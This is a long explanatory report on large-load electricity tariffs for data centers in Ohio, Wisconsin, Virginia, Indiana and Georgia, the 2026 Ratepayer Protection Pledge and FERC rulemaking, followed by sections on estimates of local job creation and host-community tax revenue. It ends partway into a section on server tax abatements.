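A large-load tariff is a rate schedule with special terms for very large customers such as data centers. Utilities filed most of the existing ones between 2024 and 2026, according to Latitude Media. These tariffs are mainly meant to keep other customers from paying for equipment that a data center requested but didn't use.

The stricter tariffs protect households fairly well from the costs of new data centers, though many older contracts are exempt. They do little about a regional capacity price that rises for everyone. Technology companies have promised more protection than this, but nobody can enforce those promises until a regulator makes them part of a rate or a contract.

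### What each clause covers

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, has one of the most detailed tariffs. The table shows how the tariff deals with each risk, based on *Data Center Tariff*, the utility's guide for applicants.

| Clause | Risk to other customers | AEP Ohio's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate customer class | The utility mixes data centers' costs with those of other businesses | All new or expanded data centers of 25 MW or more |
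| Long contract | The data center leaves before paying for its equipment | A ramp-up of up to 4 years, then 8 more years |
| Minimum bill | It uses much less power than it reserved | Up to 85% of reserved capacity |
| Collateral | It goes bankrupt | Half of all minimum charges over the contract |
| Exit fee | It wants to end the contract early | 3 years of minimum charges |
| Payment for the connection | It cancels before it opens | All construction costs, if it cancels or delays by more than 12 months |

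A company doesn't have to post collateral if it has a high credit rating and more than ten times the required amount in cash. The largest technology companies can probably meet that test, so the collateral requirement mostly affects smaller developers.

AEP Ohio asks data centers to pay the connection cost only if their project fails. Other utilities, such as Dominion in Virginia, require them to pay for their own substations from the start.

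### What a half-used data center owes

Suppose a data center reserves 200 MW from AEP Ohio but never uses more than 100 MW. A site larger than 75 MW must pay for at least 57.5 MW plus all its reserved capacity above 75 MW, but this minimum is capped at 85 percent of the capacity it reserved. The formula gives 182.5 MW here, which is over the cap, so the data center pays for 170 MW.

If the demand charge is $10 per kilowatt per month (a round number for illustration), the data center owes $20.4 million a year. It would owe $12 million if it paid only for what it used. If the equipment for 200 MW costs the utility $24 million a year, the minimum bill cuts the amount other customers must cover from $12 million to $3.6 million.

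The full 85 percent applies only to sites above about 117 MW. A 50 MW site has a minimum of 36.25 MW, or 72.5 percent.

Data centers often reserve about twice the power they use, and the minimum bill gives developers a reason to ask for less. A company that expects to peak at 100 MW could reserve about 118 MW without paying extra. The utility would then have a better idea of what to build.

Over a 12-year contract with the slowest ramp-up the tariff allows, the minimum charges for the 200 MW site come to about $221 million, so the collateral would be about $110 million. The data center could leave after nine years by paying a $61 million exit fee. That equals the minimum charges for the last three years, so it would save nothing by leaving early.

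Even if the data center stays for all 12 years, 60 percent of a cost spread evenly over 30 years is still unpaid when the contract ends.

### What happened in Ohio

AEP Ohio stopped taking new data center requests in 2023 because it couldn't serve them all. By the time its tariff took effect in July 2025, 50 customers had asked for a total of 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*.

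AEP Ohio then required each developer to control a site and pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study. Requests fell to about 13 GW at 36 sites, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. When the utility presented contracts with the full financial terms, developers signed for only 5.642 GW.

A fee of $100,000 is trivial for a project that costs billions, so most of the 17 GW that disappeared at that stage was probably speculative. The later drop from 13 GW to 5.6 GW is harder to interpret because some developers may have had serious plans but found better terms in another state.

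The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes that the tariff reduced anything. Its president says in the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) that the 30 GW was a figure for the media and that AEP never used it as a planning forecast. This is a fair objection to counting the whole drop as avoided construction, since the utility would never have built for all 30 GW. But signed contracts with minimum bills are still much better evidence of future demand than a list of requests.

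A bigger limitation is that the tariff doesn't cover most of the data centers AEP Ohio has agreed to serve. The utility signed contracts for 12,219 MW of its 17,861 MW total, or 68 percent, before the new terms took effect. Those customers are exempt for now, although a pending rate case could change that. For comparison, peak demand from all AEP Ohio customers has been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years.

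### Objections to the Ohio tariff

Ohio's utility commission, PUCO, approved one of two competing settlements. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, supported the one that passed, while Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a group of manufacturers backed the other (PUCO, 2025). The rejected settlement covered all customers above 50 MW, not just data centers, and had lower minimum bills and easier exits, News From The States reported. The Consumers' Counsel argues in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the rejected settlement would have shifted more costs to households.

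Manufacturers have since appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that a utility shouldn't be able to single out one industry. The commission singled out data centers because they pose industry-wide risks that other customers don't, according to an EPRI summary of the order. If demand for AI computing fell, for example, many data centers could cut their power use at once, while a utility's other large customers are in many different businesses.

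The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) adds that the minimum bills are raising AEP's revenue and, according to testimony from the group's expert witness, could cost customers billions. Extra revenue from data centers doesn't raise household bills by itself, and regulators can use it to lower other customers' rates. But the utility may be able to keep the money until its next rate case.

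The free-market Buckeye Institute argues in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff will hurt the households it is meant to protect. It cites the Ramsey rule, the economic principle that a utility should recover fixed costs mostly from the customers least likely to leave. Data centers can choose another state, so high charges may drive them away and leave households to pay for the grid alone.

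The minimum bill could drive some data centers elsewhere, but it raises costs only for sites that use less than 85 percent of their reserved capacity. Electricity is also a small enough part of an AI data center's costs that a moderate price increase is unlikely to decide where a company builds. If a project leaves before the utility has built anything for it, households lose a possible saving but don't have to pay for unused infrastructure.

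### Other states

Wisconsin's tariff goes further than Ohio's because it covers the cost of power plants. The Wisconsin utility, We Energies, owns its plants, while AEP Ohio operates in a state where generators compete to sell power, and its minimum bill covers only the cost of delivering electricity.

Wisconsin regulators voted in April 2026 to make We Energies' largest customers pay the full cost of the plants built for them. The utility had proposed an option in which data centers would pay 75 percent, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026). On a $1 billion plant, other customers would have had to pay the remaining $250 million. The commission also lowered the tariff's threshold from 500 MW to 100 MW, set a minimum contract of 15 years and ordered changes to limit the shifting of transmission costs.

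One commissioner said the agreement could "fundamentally reshape the utility system", according to VernonReporter's *Wisconsin regulators*. The agreement doesn't cover the whole state. Alliant Energy, another Wisconsin utility, asked regulators to approve a contract with one customer under a tariff that dates from 2000, WisPolitics reported. Regulators have to judge each contract like that separately, and what they require of one customer doesn't automatically apply to the next.

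In Virginia, Dominion proposed a new rate class for customers with a peak demand of at least 25 MW and average use of at least 75 percent of that peak, with 14-year contracts and an exit fee. The State Corporation Commission approved the class in November 2025, effective January 2027. These customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60 percent of the generating capacity. The lower minimum for generation leaves households more exposed to the cost of unused power plants than of unused lines.

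In February 2025, Indiana regulators approved a settlement setting terms for Indiana Michigan Power, a sister company of AEP Ohio. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined the settlement even though they had opposed the one in Ohio. Indiana's minimum is slightly lower than Ohio's, at 80 percent, but the contract can last longer. The companies' support makes it hard to argue that large technology companies can't accept such terms.

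Georgia's approach is more flexible. A January 2025 rule allows Georgia Power to set special terms for new customers above 100 MW, including longer contracts, minimum bills and payment for grid construction. The commission reviews each contract. How well this protects households depends on the terms the utility negotiates and how closely the commission checks them.

| Utility | Smallest customer covered | Length of contract | Minimum payment |
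|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | 25 MW | Up to 12 years | Up to 85% of reserved wires capacity |
| We Energies, Wisconsin | 100 MW | At least 15 years | Full cost of power plants built for the customer |
| Dominion, Virginia | 25 MW with steady use | 14 years | 85% of wires capacity, 60% of generation |
| Indiana Michigan Power | 70 MW at one site | 12 years plus a ramp-up of up to 5 | 80% of reserved capacity |
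| Georgia Power | 100 MW | Set in each contract | Set in each contract |

None of these tariffs has yet been tested by an event such as a large data center closing or a downturn in the AI industry. The only measurable result so far is the shorter queue in Ohio.

### The White House pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. They guaranteed that their data centers would not raise household electricity costs (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026).

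Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the new power supply they need and to pay for all the grid upgrades that serve them. They also agreed to "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates whether or not they use the power.

On paper this covers more than most tariffs, because it includes new power plants as well as wires. But the proclamation sets no deadline for the new supply and doesn't require it to be in the same grid region as the data center. It also doesn't set a percentage for the minimum payment, one of the main points of dispute in Ohio. Four of the seven companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) had opposed the stricter terms there.

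Latitude Media points out that the pledge has no enforcement mechanism. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, describes it as industry self-commitment in place of new legal requirements. If a company breaks its promise, a household has no obvious way to make it pay. By contrast, once a state commission approves a tariff, the utility must charge that rate and the customer must pay it.

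In July 2026, the administration extended the pledge to utilities, data center developers and governors. The new signers include AEP's operating companies, the Tennessee Valley Authority and Georgia's governor, according to the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026). The utilities' participation could matter more than the technology companies', because utilities write the tariffs that commissions approve. But several of the new signers said the pledge confirms what they already do, so it may not change much.

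A bill in the House of Representatives, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would require state regulators to consider a federal standard for recovering the cost of grid upgrades from large customers, but states could still reject the standard. Microsoft and Google had endorsed the bill by June 2026.

### Companies' own promises

Some companies have made separate commitments. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. Anthropic, which was not among the seven companies that signed the March pledge, said in February that it would pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need and cover price increases that its demand causes for other customers.

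The promise to cover price increases is the most ambitious of these and the hardest to check, because one company's share of an increase is even harder to calculate than the disputed total for all data centers. A company could owe a lot or very little, depending on whether the calculation treats its data center as the last to arrive.

### Data centers that supply their own power

A data center with its own power plant and no grid connection adds nothing to the utility's network costs or to demand in the capacity auction. It can still raise household bills by competing for gas and scarce turbines.

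Most companies also want a grid connection, at least for backup, and then the effect on the auction price depends on whether the power plant is new. If a data center takes 300 MW from an existing nuclear plant, the region loses that supply, which affects the price about as much as 300 MW of extra demand would. To cancel this effect, the data center would need about 360 MW of new plants, given PJM's 20 percent reserve target.

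On-site power plants can also cause disputes over who pays for the grid. Suppose a 300 MW data center has 250 MW of its own generators. Under PJM's old rules, it could subtract their output from its demand and pay transmission charges on only the remaining 50 MW. But if the generators fail, it might need all 300 MW from the grid.

FERC ruled against this kind of netting in December 2025. It found that PJM's planning did not fully account for the demand behind such generators, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. In June 2026, FERC largely upheld the ruling and told PJM to base the exemption for small sites on the customer's demand rather than the size of its generator, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

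PJM now has to offer new kinds of transmission service to data centers that share a connection with a power plant. A data center can reserve a fixed amount of grid power, take power only when the grid has some to spare, or use a temporary service while the utility builds upgrades. The data center in the example could reserve just 50 MW, but it would need equipment that cuts its power use whenever its generators fail. This is fairer to other customers because the data center pays for less grid power only if the grid has to supply less.

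### Federal rules for large customers

In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked FERC to take charge of how large customers connect to the transmission system. The department proposed standard rules for customers of 20 MW or more and suggested that they pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they require.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend or change their rules. The orders stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). They apply to new customers of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC told PJM to avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements, so the new rules, like Ohio's tariff, will mostly not cover data centers that already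 have contracts.

FERC's main protection for other customers is a cost recovery agreement. The utility or supplier that buys transmission service for a data center would guarantee a minimum payment toward the grid's costs, backed by collateral. *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, explains that the agreement covers data centers that never open. It should also keep existing customers from paying for upgrades before a data center starts to use power.

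The agreement doesn't settle how utilities divide the cost of those upgrades. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM doesn't address this (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC left the division of retail costs to the states, which can create separate customer classes and charge data centers for the upgrades.

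To bill data centers for the costs they cause, states need to know what those costs are, and utilities have often combined them with other transmission spending. On November 16, 2026, PJM proposed publishing the cost of upgrades for large customers so that states can bill them, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). It also proposed studying new power plants and new large customers together, in one year instead of two. PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, which would be by mid-March 2027.

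Other grid operators filed proposals on flexible demand, new supply and cost transparency at the same time (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to rule on them, so none of these changes protects households yet.

### The price that tariffs don't reach

A data center that pays for its own lines, substation and share of capacity can still raise the price that everyone else pays for capacity. In the year that began in June 2026, data centers added up to about $9 a month to the bill of a PJM household that pays the full auction price. AEP Ohio's minimum bill doesn't reduce that amount, because it recovers the cost of wires and doesn't affect what power plants charge.

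The gap is smaller where utilities own their plants. If a Wisconsin data center pays the full cost of a new plant, other customers can keep using the older plants at roughly the same cost as before.

In market states such as Ohio, strict tariffs can still help households indirectly by making forecasts more accurate. In September 2025, AEP asked PJM to add 11.1 GW of new data center demand in Ohio to its forecast. AEP arrived at this figure by taking 85 percent of the 13 GW for which developers had paid study fees (AEP 2025). Developers later signed contracts for about half of the 11.1 GW. If utilities counted only signed contracts, PJM would buy less capacity for data centers that may never open, and households in all 13 of its states could pay less.

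The benefit would come too late to affect recent bills, because AEP expected the demand in its request to start in 2031, after the years covered by the auctions held so far. The manufacturers' association said in February 2026 that AEP had not changed what it tells PJM, while AEP Ohio told state regulators that PJM's transmission planning would now use the lower figure.

The Department of Energy wants to make such corrections routine. It urged PJM to track which projects open and which are late, smaller than planned or canceled, so that the cost of new power plants can go to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

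Better forecasts would not help if the data centers open and supply is still short. The most direct remedy is to require new data centers to bring new supply. PJM's market monitor wanted them to wait until there was enough capacity, but FERC denied its complaint, RTO Insider reported. PJM preferred to connect them sooner and cut their power during shortages if they had not brought enough new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

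A state could try to impose the requirement itself, as a condition of retail service. It would have little incentive to act alone, because a lower capacity price would mostly benefit households in other states, and the developer could move to one of those states.

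## How many local jobs do data centers create?

A data center could pay off for its host community by creating jobs, even if it raises household bills. The most careful recent estimate is that a typical county gains about 100 to 200 lasting jobs. Construction can employ more than a thousand people at its peak but ends within a few years. Some studies find much larger gains in metropolitan areas, while research on Texas finds almost none. Promises of many thousands of jobs usually come from models that count every job connected with the spending, including jobs for people who would have been working anyway.

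### Construction, permanent and spillover jobs

Skinner (2026) reports in *How many jobs do data centers create?* that developers often add construction and permanent jobs together in their announcements, although the permanent staff is sometimes less than a tenth of the construction workforce. The mayor of De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, expects data centers to bring 150 to 200 jobs, according to Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*.

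Data centers employ few people for their size. According to JLARC, a typical data center has one worker per 5,000 square feet, while some distribution centers have one per 650 square feet. A distribution center of the same size could therefore employ almost eight times as many people. Data center jobs pay well, though, averaging about $100,000 a year in Virginia, including contractors.

Spillover jobs are jobs at the data center's suppliers and at the shops, restaurants and other businesses where its workers spend their pay. Economists have to estimate these jobs because nobody can count them by visiting the site.

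### How spending becomes 74,000 jobs

The best-known estimate is JLARC's figure of 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, just over 1 percent of the state's employment. Economists at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center calculated it for JLARC with IMPLAN, a widely used input-output model. An input-output model is a table of what each industry buys from the others, how much it pays its workers, and how much of that money stays in the area.

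The economists first worked out how much spending reached Virginia businesses. Companies spent an average of $21.5 billion a year on new data centers between fiscal years 2021 and 2023. The economists counted all the construction spending but only a quarter of the equipment spending, because most servers come from elsewhere. They left out land, since buying it only transfers money between owners. That left $7.9 billion a year, or 37 percent of the total.

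IMPLAN then converts this spending into direct jobs, such as electricians on the site. It adds the jobs at their suppliers (called indirect jobs) and the jobs that depend on workers' household spending (called induced jobs). Each business that receives money spends some of it locally, and the model follows the money through every later round. In its simplest form, with c as the share of each dollar that recipients spend again in the area, the calculation is:

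**total local sales = initial local spending ÷ (1 − c)**

In the Virginia estimate, $7.9 billion of initial spending led to $13.3 billion of total sales, so c is about 0.41. Each dollar leads to another 41 cents of sales, then 17 cents, then 7, and so on, for a total of about $1.70. The actual model uses separate figures for each industry.

| Phase | Direct jobs | Indirect jobs | Induced jobs | Total |
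|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 35,100 | 9,900 | 14,000 | 59,000 |
| Operations | 4,400 | 6,600 | 3,800 | 14,800 |
| Both | 39,500 | 16,600 | 17,800 | 73,900 |

Four-fifths of the jobs depend on construction, so Virginia would lose most of them if companies stopped building. The figures are also yearly, so adding several years together would count the same electrician more than once.

The 14,800 operations jobs come to about 100 for each of Virginia's roughly 150 data center sites. The table shows more than two spillover jobs for every direct one partly because the model counts contractors who work full-time at a data center, about half the workforce, as employees of a supplier. If they are counted as data center staff, each worker on site supports less than one job elsewhere.

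The results also depend on how well the model describes the industry. In IMPLAN's standard category for data processing, companies spend less than 1 percent of their budget on electricity and 24 percent on pay. The Weldon Cooper economists changed these shares to 40 and 15 percent to match real data centers. The higher electricity share alone reduced the estimated number of jobs per direct employee by about 20 percent, so a study that uses the standard category will probably overstate the spillovers.

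### Jobs that workers would have had anyway

A more basic problem is that an input-output model counts all the jobs connected with the spending. It doesn't measure the county's net gain, which is the number of jobs it has minus the number it would have had without the data center.

Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that input-output models in effect assume an unlimited supply of available workers, so they count every new opening as an additional job for the region. Suppose a data center hires 100 local electricians, 70 of whom leave other construction jobs in the county. The model counts 100 jobs, but if the previous employers can't replace the 70, the county has gained only 30. The assumption is closer to the truth in a recession than when electricians are already scarce.

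JLARC subtracted about 5,000 jobs that Virginia would have supported if it had collected the sales tax it waived for data centers and spent the money on other things. The remaining 69,000 jobs still include those held by workers who would have found other jobs.

Industry groups publish higher totals. NVTC (2026), a Northern Virginia technology trade group, says that data centers supported more than 112,000 jobs and nearly $40 billion of economic activity in Virginia in 2025. Some of the increase over JLARC's figure probably reflects the industry's rapid growth. But the dollar figure is easy to misread because total sales count the same value more than once. For example, steel is counted when a supplier sells it to a builder and again as part of the price of the finished data center. JLARC estimated total sales of $19 billion but a contribution to Virginia's GDP of only $9.1 billion.

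*One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) gives a total of 5,200 jobs for one such data center. If Virginia's average of 100 operations jobs per site is a fair guide, nearly all of the 5,200 would have to be temporary. *New data centers could create more than 120K Illinois jobs* (Dougherty and Szalinski, 2026) reports a projection of more than 120,000 jobs from new data centers in the state, most of them also temporary.

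### Jobs in the industry itself

Economists estimate the net gain in jobs by comparing places that got a data center with similar places that didn't. As with electricity rates, a fair comparison is difficult because developers prefer growing counties.

The answer can depend heavily on the comparison used. Bahar and Wright estimated in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (May 2026) that a county's first large data center raised total private employment by 4 to 5 percent within about six years, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county. They compared each of 93 counties with a weighted average of counties that had no large data center but had previously followed the same employment trend.

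They have since replaced this result. Their revised study, which they summarize in a brief for Brookings, compares places where developers built data centers with places where developers announced one and then canceled it. Developers had chosen both sets of places, so both probably had suitable land, power and fiber, and recent growth. The new sample has about 1,500 data centers and 52 canceled projects.

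In the revised study, jobs in data processing rose by 56 percent over the first decade of operations, and jobs in telecommunications rose by 43 percent. These percentages are large because the industries are small in most places. A typical county gained about 100 to 200 jobs, depending on the type of data center.

Straight Arrow still quotes the old figure of 4 to 5 percent, and so does Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, as reprinted in the magazine Site Selection. The revised study should replace it, although its sample of 52 canceled projects is small and developers don't cancel at random. The comparison overstates the jobs that data centers create if developers canceled where the local economy was weakening, and understates them if prosperous counties were more likely to block projects.

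Telecommunications jobs grew around hyperscale sites but not colocation ones. The Brookings brief attributes this to hyperscale sites' demand for fiber connections and network operations. Another possible reason is that government statistics count many data center workers under telecommunications. JLARC reports that an examination of Virginia data center jobs found 41 percent listed under data processing and about 44 percent under telecommunications. Some of the apparent spillover could therefore be the data centers' own staff.

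Hicks used Texas's records of tax-exempt sites to compare employment in 254 counties before and after data centers opened. He estimated a gain of 153 data-processing jobs for each new data center, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. He found no gain in the wider information sector, which also includes telecommunications and publishing, and concludes that new data center jobs replaced others in that sector. Nationally, telephone and cable companies have lost 294,000 jobs since 2010 while data processing has gained 256,000, and some workers may be counted in both figures because their jobs were given a new industry code.

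The Texas and national estimates are closer than they seem. Hicks's estimate for Texas, a gain of 153 jobs, is in the middle of Bahar and Wright's national range of 100 to 200. Hicks treats the gain as zero because it isn't statistically significant, but a gain of that size would be hard to detect in one state's data. The main disagreement is over whether other jobs disappeared at the same time. Bahar and Wright's revised results are some evidence against such losses, because telecommunications jobs rose around hyperscale sites.

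Hicks also found about 195 additional jobs in nonresidential building construction for each data center that opened. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Hicks, Boyce and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the research, finds only a short-term increase in construction employment growth and negligible long-term increases in demand for workers.

### Total employment

Other studies find that data centers create many more jobs outside their own industry. Yue and Zeng found that total employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and by about 3.5 percent in the longer term. The number of businesses rose by 4.7 percent.

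Alvarez and colleagues estimated in the May 2026 version of their paper that, between 1995 and 2020, each 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue raised a county's total employment by 3.9 percent. When they compared only counties in the same state, the estimate fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. In their revised paper, they still find lasting gains in employment and in the number of businesses.

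A gain of 3.5 percent is surprisingly large for an industry with so few workers. The median county in Bahar and Wright's first study had roughly 100,000 private jobs, so 3.5 percent would be about 3,500 jobs. Bahar and Wright cite research in which each new high-tech job supports about 2.5 jobs in local services. At that rate, a data center with 200 staff would support about 700 jobs, including its own, and a county would need five such data centers to gain 3,500.

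Alvarez and colleagues' estimate depends even more on jobs in other industries. When they left out data-processing jobs, the estimated increase in total employment hardly changed, at 3.8 percent. Either data centers attract many other businesses, or the counties that got them would have grown faster anyway.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it compares | Jobs | Wages and income | Home prices |
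|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, revised | Places with built and canceled projects | Data processing up 56%, telecommunications up 43% | Wages flat | Up 2–5% |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after their first data center, and similar counties with none | Total up 0.9%, later 3.5% | Wages up 5%, household income up 1.9% | Not reported |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Counties with more and less data center growth | Total up 3.9% per 2.7-fold rise in revenue | Total wages up 5.9%, total income up 8.2% | Up about 8% |
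| Alvarez and colleagues, revised | The same, with a new method | Total up | Both up | Up |
| Hicks and colleagues | Texas counties with and without data centers | No lasting gain | Not reported | Not reported |

The control group is probably the most important difference between the studies. Bahar and Wright found that counties with data centers had been growing faster than others before the data centers arrived. In the Site Selection reprint, they say a simple comparison would overstate the effect on jobs by a factor of three. Yue and Zeng chose similar counties for comparison, which may remove only part of this bias.

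The studies also measure different amounts of data center activity. Hicks estimates the effect of each additional data center. Yue and Zeng measure changes after a county gets its first data center, so their long-term result can include the effects of later ones. They found larger gains in counties that attracted several data centers within five years. About half the counties in Bahar and Wright's first study also later attracted more data centers. Alvarez and colleagues measure total revenue, so their result describes growth in the whole local industry. A county that expects only one data center shouldn't expect gains as large as these.

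New AI campuses will employ more people than the smaller sites that these studies mostly cover, but probably fewer per dollar invested. Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, which broke ground in 2017, has more than 300 operations jobs for an investment of over $2.5 billion, or about $8 million per job. In *Artificial Jobs* (2026), the campaign group Food & Water Watch cites an Anthropic plan to invest $50 billion and create 800 permanent jobs, or about $62 million per job.

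A large AI campus could in theory attract other technology companies. Ball State CBER's *A Data Center Study* (2025), a column by Hicks, reported that Texas data centers over 100,000 square feet appeared to raise professional and technical employment, though he called the finding tentative. Hicks and colleagues no longer find this effect in their 2026 paper. They suggest that AI training doesn't need to be close to its users, so other technology firms have little reason to move nearby.

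### Wages, income and home prices

Findings are more consistent for home prices than for wages. In Bahar and Wright's revised results, home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent while wages stayed flat. The owner of a $300,000 home would gain $6,000 to $15,000. Renters and first-time buyers may face higher costs with no increase in pay.

Alvarez and colleagues estimate a larger effect on home prices in the May version of their paper. A 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue added 17.7 percentage points to home price growth between 1995 and 2020. Prices in the average county more than doubled over that period, so a typical home was worth about 8 percent more in 2020 than it would otherwise have been.

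Their income results are county totals, which don't show whether individual workers gained. Total wages on tax returns rose by 5.9 percent, and so did the number of returns, so wages per return barely changed. This is consistent with Bahar and Wright's finding. Total income rose by 8.2 percent, or about 2 percent per return, so that gain came from sources other than wages, such as business profits or investments.

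Yue and Zeng find that wages rose by 5 percent, while other studies find flat wages. The type of operator could explain part of the difference, since Yue and Zeng find larger wage gains around data centers run by major technology companies than around those run by smaller firms. The choice of control group could also explain part of it, because pay tends to rise faster in growing counties.

### Why rural counties gain less

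Nearly all the job gains that Yue and Zeng found were in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent. The effects on both were negligible in rural counties. Developers are now choosing sparsely populated areas, where a national average will overstate the likely gains.

A rural data center often has fewer than 100 permanent workers and brings in many specialized services from outside the county, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, an article about the study. Metropolitan counties already have electrical contractors, equipment suppliers and engineering firms that can do this work, as well as more places for workers to spend their pay.

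Because of these differences, two data centers with identical staff could have very different effects on their local economies. As a hypothetical example, suppose each pays 100 workers a total of $10 million a year. In a metropolitan county where 80 of the workers live locally, and residents and businesses spend 40 percent of their income within the county, that payroll leads to about $5.3 million of local sales, including later rounds of spending. In a rural county where only 30 of the workers live locally and people spend 10 percent of their income there, it leads to about $330,000.

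Part of the measured gap between metropolitan and rural counties may have other causes. Metropolitan counties with data centers may have been growing faster for unrelated reasons, which would exaggerate the gains attributed to data centers. In a rural county with 10,000 jobs, 100 new ones would raise employment by only 1 percent, which could be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year changes. Yue and Zeng did find a small drop in rural unemployment, so some residents probably find work.

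### Residents, newcomers and commuters

None of these studies tracks where workers lived before a data center arrived. Employment statistics generally count jobs where people work, so a job counts toward the host county even if the worker lives in another one. Yue told KERA News in *Are data centers actually going to help the economy?* that someone who travels to a rural data center may not choose to live there, in which case local businesses get little of that person's spending. This could explain the weak rural results, but he didn't offer data on commuting.

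Tax returns are more useful for this question because they count people where they live. Alvarez and colleagues found a rise in returns, which suggests that more residents had income. Some of the additional filers may be locals who found work, but many are probably newcomers, which would also help explain the higher home prices. A county can therefore gain jobs and total income while its existing residents gain much less.

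Construction jobs are especially likely to go to outsiders in places with few skilled tradespeople. Northern Virginia, by contrast, has had enough steady construction for residents to train for these jobs. A representative of the area's electrical workers' union told JLARC that data centers had increased the union's apprenticeship classes from 300 people to 500 in several years. Many workers there can move from one data center project to the next without leaving the state, and some equipment suppliers have opened or expanded nearby. In a rural county with a single campus, a resident who trains as an electrician for that project may have to leave the county to find the next job.

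## How much tax revenue do host communities keep?

Property tax is usually a much larger benefit to a host community than jobs. Prince William County, Virginia, expects $549.7 million in tax revenue from data centers and their computer equipment in fiscal 2027, up from about $52 million in fiscal 2020, Potomac Local News reported. The 2027 figure is about 28 percent of the county's general fund taxes. A county that waives most of the property tax on a data center to attract it may keep only a small part of what it could have collected.

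State governments do worse, because most exempt data center equipment from sales tax and recover little of that money through other taxes. Whether an exemption is worth its cost depends mainly on how much of the investment would have come without it. Estimates of that share range from 10 to 70 percent.

### What governments tax

| Tax on | Who usually receives it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
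| Land and buildings | County, city and school district | Decades |
| Servers and other equipment in use | County, city and school district | Falls quickly until the company buys new equipment |
| Equipment purchases | Mostly the state, often with a local share | Returns with each replacement, but most states exempt it |
| Electricity | The state, or school districts in parts of Kentucky | As long as the site runs |

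Where local governments can tax servers, that tax often raises the most revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, taxes real estate at $0.805 per $100 of assessed value and data center equipment at $4.15, according to the Blue Ridge Leader. A building assessed at $1 billion would owe about $8 million a year, and servers assessed at the same value would owe $41.5 million.

Power capacity can also affect the tax on a building. When a data center leases space to tenants, Prince William County (2025) values it by the megawatts available to them, so the tax on two buildings of the same size can be very different.

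Servers lose their value much faster than buildings. Virginia's economic development agency assumes that companies replace servers every five years, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), though more companies now keep them longer. Local assessors typically value servers at a smaller percentage of their original price each year.

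A tax on electricity doesn't have this problem. Most Kentucky counties have a 3 percent utility tax that goes to local schools. A tax attorney quoted in *States diverge on data center tax incentives* (Leddy, 2026) calculated that a 650 MW data center running at 90 percent of capacity could more than double funding per student in one of the state's smallest districts. At the average US industrial price of 8.62 cents per kWh, the tax on that data center's electricity would raise about $13 million a year.

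School districts don't always keep the extra property tax a data center brings in. Many states guarantee each district a certain amount of funding and pay the part it can't raise locally. If the guarantee is $20 million and a district raises $8 million, the state pays the other $12 million. If a data center then adds $3 million to local revenue, state aid falls to $9 million and the schools still have $20 million.

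How much state school aid a community loses when a data center arrives depends on what the state's formula counts as local wealth. Virginia's formula counts real estate, residents' income and retail sales, so the value of a data center's building reduces state aid to local schools, but the value of its servers doesn't.

### Ten years of tax on one set of servers

An abatement is a negotiated cut in a company's taxes. Its cost to the county depends on its timing as well as its size, because servers are worth most, and would be taxed most, when they are new.

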